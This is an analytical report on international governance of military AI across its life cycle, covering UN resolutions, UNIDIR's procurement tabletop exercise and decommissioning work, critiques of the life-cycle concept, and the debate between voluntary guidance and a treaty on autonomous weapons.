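This shows who is involved more clearly than UNIDIR's list does, since it separates the political leader, the operational commander and the unit in the field. It is no clearer about when each step happens, because testing has its own stage but also takes place during development and procurement, and the commission accepts that stages may overlap or change order.

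Five activities continue throughout the life cycle: legal and ethical evaluation, recording responsibility and passing on knowledge, training, testing and maintenance, and risk assessment. The commission considers them useful even to states that do not organise their work by stage, such as the United Kingdom, whose approach it describes as "lifecycle-agnostic". If the five activities work in any order, carrying them out matters more than the exact list of stages.

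The commission goes further than the road map on several controls. It recommends more frequent testing of systems that learn from experience, and legal audits after deployment, which could pick up changes in the law as well as in the system. It wants armed forces to map each person's duties across the life cycle so that responsibility is not lost between departments. It finds that the documents civilian developers use to describe models and datasets are useful but insufficient for armed forces, which have to deal with secrecy and with enemies who try to deceive their systems. Commanders would also need qualified staff to explain the documents.

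The road map and the commission differ on one legal point. Step 6 of the road map would make commanders responsible for AI systems "just as with human subordinates". The commission warns against applying the doctrine of command responsibility in this way. Under that doctrine, a commander answers for subordinates' crimes that he or she should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software cannot commit a crime or face punishment, so it is a poor match for a human subordinate. The commission's approach is safer because it keeps attention on what people decided and what they knew at the time, which also makes good records more important.

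### The life cycle in the UN's 2025 reports

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), dated 5 June, summarises states' replies to resolution 79/239. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes it as the Secretary-General's first report on military AI. The summary is without prejudice to each state's position, so states have not necessarily agreed on the points it includes. The resolution itself remained the closest thing to a common position on the life cycle.

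UNIDIR had published a briefing note to help states prepare their submissions, so the replies were not wholly independent of its advice. Organisations outside government could also contribute, but only in English, and Afina and Persi Paoli complain that it is unclear how much these contributions influence the final text. The ICRC contributed. Michael Karimian of Microsoft, UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, told the session in Norway that the company's submission emphasised life-cycle management, as UNIDIR did.

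A separate United Nations report from 2025 is more direct, calling a "whole-of-life approach" to AI in military and other security uses "critical". It describes the approach as finding points to intervene, from design to decommissioning, and says a growing number of states have adopted national strategies that support it. Those strategies show that governments accept the idea, but they do not show whether anyone is carrying out the checks.

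## Late 2025 to December 2026: putting the approach into practice, and its critics

### Resolution 80/58 and the first UN talks

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, its second on military AI, again on a draft from the Netherlands and South Korea. States reaffirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) lists the resolution's eleven stages, which are the same as those in resolution 79/239 and in the same odd order.

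States' positions had changed more than the resolution's wording. The vote was 167 to 5, according to a United Nations press release. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Israel and the United States had supported the 2024 resolution. The US delegation now argued that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. The delegation was probably objecting to the new mandate for states to meet for three days in 2026 to discuss military AI and possible next steps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would then summarise the talks for the Assembly.

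The Assembly gave less support to a more specific text, which demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against it. The comparison is loose because nuclear-armed states have their own reasons for resisting such demands, but it suggests that the life-cycle approach attracts votes partly because it commits states to so little.

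The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. UNIDIR advised the Spanish hosts, as it had the Dutch and South Korean hosts before them. According to UNIDIR (2026), the summit's outcome document prioritised putting the principles of responsible AI into practice. By then many governments preferred to negotiate inside the UN. Participants in the consultations before the summit suggested that REAIM concentrate on helping states apply what they had already agreed.

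The UN meeting followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. Experts described current uses, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April. The United States did not attend. Participants considered options ranging from exchanges of information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, but Russia opposed any binding measure. The participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

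At the meeting, Argüello, of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, pressed for help with two neglected stages, procurement and decommissioning. Most states will buy or license military AI, and the supplier may still control the updates, the cloud service and access to the data. Argüello wants buyers to examine these dependencies, and the supplier's duties to its own government, before they sign. Retiring a system should include deleting data, cancelling passwords and other credentials, and preventing anyone from reusing the model without permission. By this standard, a system's life cycle ends only when the system "can no longer create risk", which could be long after the military stops using it.

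The Dutch and South Korean resolution passed for the third year running in autumn 2026, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The article almost certainly refers to the First Committee's vote, because it appeared around the start of November and the full Assembly normally votes in December.

### How buyers ranked the checks

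UNIDIR had meanwhile tested how officials would choose between life-cycle controls when they could not have them all. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations during 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, with some people joining online. At each, UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise for state delegations and selected experts from outside government. Afina reported the results in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which UNIDIR launched at A Coruña.

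Participants played officials who had two months to buy three systems during a fictional, escalating conflict: an electronic warfare system to disrupt enemy radio, infrared and radar signals; a swarm of uncrewed stealth vehicles for surveillance; and a decision-support system to advise commanders, including on the use of force.

UNIDIR supplied ten possible safeguards, and each participant voted for three per system. Four would give the buyer contract clauses for regular legal and performance reviews, and full control of maintenance and decommissioning. Another three were access to training data and test records, third-party audits, and digital forensics after an incident. The last three would require the supplier to keep the system reliable throughout its life, require it to disclose weaknesses found after the sale, and let it monitor the system through a "backdoor".

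Attendance differed between regions, so Afina converted each measure's votes in a region into a percentage of all the votes cast there for that system. The table shows four of the ten measures.

| System and measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare: legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
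| Electronic warfare: reliability | 15.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Electronic warfare: maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| Electronic warfare: decommissioning | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Swarm: legal reviews | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| Swarm: reliability | 22.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| Swarm: maintenance | 15.2 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Swarm: decommissioning | 3.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
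| Decision support: legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Decision support: reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Decision support: maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Decision support: decommissioning | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

If voters had no preference, each measure would receive 10% of the votes. Because everyone had three votes, no measure could receive more than about 33%, and multiplying a measure's share by three gives the rough proportion of people who chose it. About half the voters in every region therefore chose repeated legal reviews for the decision-support system, which was the most consistent result across regions. For electronic warfare, fewer than one in ten voters in the West Asia and Middle East group chose legal reviews.

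The result is also relevant to the legal argument of 2024, because a buyer could use a clause in the purchase contract to insist on repeated reviews whether or not Article 36 requires them.

Decommissioning got no more than 6.5% in any region, which fits UNIDIR's complaint in 2024 that people neglect the end of the life cycle. But the exercise was bound to depress the figure, because people with two months to equip a force for a war are unlikely to spend one of three votes on disposing of the equipment. The word "backdoor" in that option probably did not help either. Afina notes that a low share does not mean voters thought a measure unimportant.

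Some of the regional columns rest on very few people. Afina publishes shares, not counts, but every Latin American and Caribbean figure for electronic warfare is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, as eight people with three votes each would produce. If so, seven people chose reliability (29.2%), and one changed vote would move a share by about four points. The European and North American figures for the same system are consistent with ten voters, and the African figures with about 45. Afina treats the results as indicative and not as regional positions.

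There are smaller problems too. The Asia-Pacific group considered vehicles at sea, while the others considered aircraft. The European and North American shares for decision support add up to 93.4% rather than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Afina writes that access to pre-deployment information, maintenance and reliability together took a substantial share of the electronic warfare vote in every region, but access to pre-deployment information received no votes in Latin America and the Caribbean.

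The discussions around the votes may be more useful than the percentages. Many participants wanted to take over maintenance completely, but most of them said their states lacked the people and skills to do it. Third-party audits could supply some of that expertise but might expose military secrets. Participants suggested vetting the auditors or giving the job to a parliamentary body.

In the second half of the exercise, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, participants reviewed an incident. The AI system had worked as instructed but still caused unintended consequences, and then it malfunctioned. Participants proposed suspending the system at once, sending in a forensic team and checking the contract to see what the supplier was liable for. Buyers in the Global South might otherwise have no legal recourse against a foreign supplier. Several remedies concerned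 the system's design. For example, a commander's screen should show the estimated harm to civilians, and if it displays a "success rate", the supplier should explain what counts as success.

### UNIDIR's own projects

UNIDIR began several projects in 2026 to fill such gaps, and most are still at an early stage. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched the drafting of a framework for companies. UNIDIR's news report describes what was launched as a set of voluntary guidelines, but the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* calls the framework "proposed" and invites companies to help write it. The finished text should tell suppliers what responsible conduct involves and help governments decide what to ask of them.

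The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Some others have chosen to stay anonymous. Contributing does not commit a company to anything. Suppliers know best what they can realistically document or test, but they also have an interest in a low standard. Secrecy about who took part will make it harder for outsiders to judge whose interests shaped the text.

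The decommissioning project, which UNIDIR announced in March 2026, is due to run for two years. The researchers will start by asking when software reaches the end of its life. A targeting model may run just as it did on its first day and still be unsafe because the enemy has changed its vehicles. They plan to develop a framework for deciding when a system is no longer fit for purpose, compare ways of retiring one, and study repurposing as a form of decommissioning. Repurposing is the difficult case because moving a border surveillance tool to a war zone, for example, ends one use and starts another that nobody has tested. UNIDIR hopes the work will inform international technical standards.

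On 19 October 2026, UNIDIR published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which covers technical, legal and political considerations and follows a 2024 draft. The guidelines are advisory, so their effect will depend on the strategies governments write with them.

In June, UNIDIR (2026) presented the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a "global, permanent platform". The Centre brings together RAISE, the institute's annual AI conference, its database of national policies and the industry framework, so much of it is older work under a new name. A permanent centre could still matter for an approach that requires attention over decades, particularly at an institute that depends on voluntary contributions.

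### Two meanings of "life cycle"

Shortly before the June talks, four academics, including Dorsey and Assaad, warned in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that people who agree on the life cycle may mean different things by it. They explain that engineers mean a sequence of phases, from planning to decommissioning, with particular tests at each. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often mean a continuing relationship, with no fixed order, between the system and the people and institutions around it.

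The difference affects who has to act. If an army starts using a surveillance tool to choose targets without altering the software, an engineer could reasonably record that the system is still in its operation phase and that nothing has happened. A lawyer would see a major change, because the tool now helps to decide who is attacked. Dorsey and colleagues also point out that the most important question, whether to have the system at all, comes before the engineers start work.

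Critics fear that a framework that names life-cycle stages without specifying real oversight will become a checklist and make harmful uses look responsible. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross gave much the same warning in 2025, and that criticism can still be made of UNIDIR's road map.

Their remedies are documentation and feedback. From the planning phase onwards, a force would record what a system is for, what its designers assumed, how it was tested, where it performs badly and when people reviewed its output. Incident reports and operational experience would then inform the next design, test or purchase. Paperwork can also become a checklist, and the Patriot case showed that knowing about a fault does not ensure that it is corrected. Feedback is therefore more valuable than documentation, but also harder to enforce.

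Dorsey and colleagues want to repair the life-cycle approach rather than abandon it. Assaad leads UNIDIR's decommissioning project, which will have to reconcile the two meanings. A definition of "no longer fit for purpose" based only on the software would not cover the surveillance tool described above. If the project produces a test that also covers changes of use, it will answer much of the criticism.

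### Buying faster than the checks allow

Armed forces have a more practical complaint, that the approach takes time. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011, whereas AI companies told a British parliamentary committee that they measure product timelines in weeks or months. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a SIPRI study, describes how three states are trying to close that gap.

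Ukraine has gone furthest. Through Brave1, a state programme set up in April 2023, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but the government has published little about how it works. Because units buy directly, this review may be the only legal check on a product before it reaches the front. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence.

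In August 2023, the United States announced its Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The plan was to buy them through a route that avoids the usual acquisition regulations. The Pentagon says its rules on testing and senior approval still apply. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how officials can follow those rules on such a timetable, or under a January 2026 order to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force.

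**The United Kingdom** adopted a procurement model in 2024 that allows at most five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. Suppliers deliver a basic version quickly and then improve it. Each military command has a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the defence ministry began a pilot for testing AI models against common benchmarks. The procurement model itself contains no guidance on how buyers should take the ministry's commitments on responsible AI into account.

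Goussac and Boulanin argue that faster buying need not mean fewer checks. Talking to suppliers early lets officials ask whether they need the system, and buying in successive versions lets them review it several times. They recommend that states write their legal duties and AI commitments into procurement rules, publish what they expect of suppliers (such as acceptable error rates and testing protocols), and discuss procurement in international talks. They also insist that buyers keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims.

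This is a good answer for a state with its own laboratories, but the participants who told Afina that they could not maintain advanced systems would also struggle to test them, and would have to share evaluators or rely on someone else's. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge a further risk of close contact with suppliers, which is that companies may end up deciding what the military needs. They drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop but still found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments once they speed up, and nobody outside those ministries can yet say whether the checks remain in place.

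### Guidance or a treaty

Campaigners against autonomous weapons object that voluntary management leaves the basic choice to each army. They want new law that forbids some weapons and guarantees human control over force, and they can point to large majorities in UN votes. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that created a new UN forum on these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A later Stop Killer Robots headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, shows similar support.

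An army could follow all of UNIDIR's advice and still produce a well-tested, well-documented weapon that campaigners think should not exist. UNIDIR's 2025 road map answers that voluntary norms do not exclude binding ones. That is legally true, and the two can help each other, since a state bound by a treaty would need design records and repeated tests to show that it was complying. The worry that governments opposed to a treaty can cite their voluntary commitments as a reason not to negotiate one is harder to dismiss.

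The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in a compromise between the two positions. After five days and a night of negotiation, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, and Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition had weakened the deal.

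Even a strong instrument on autonomous weapons would leave much of military AI to national checks. It would probably not cover the decision-support system in UNIDIR's exercise, because that system only advises a commander. Yet voters in every region wanted repeated legal reviews more consistently for that system than for any other in the exercise.
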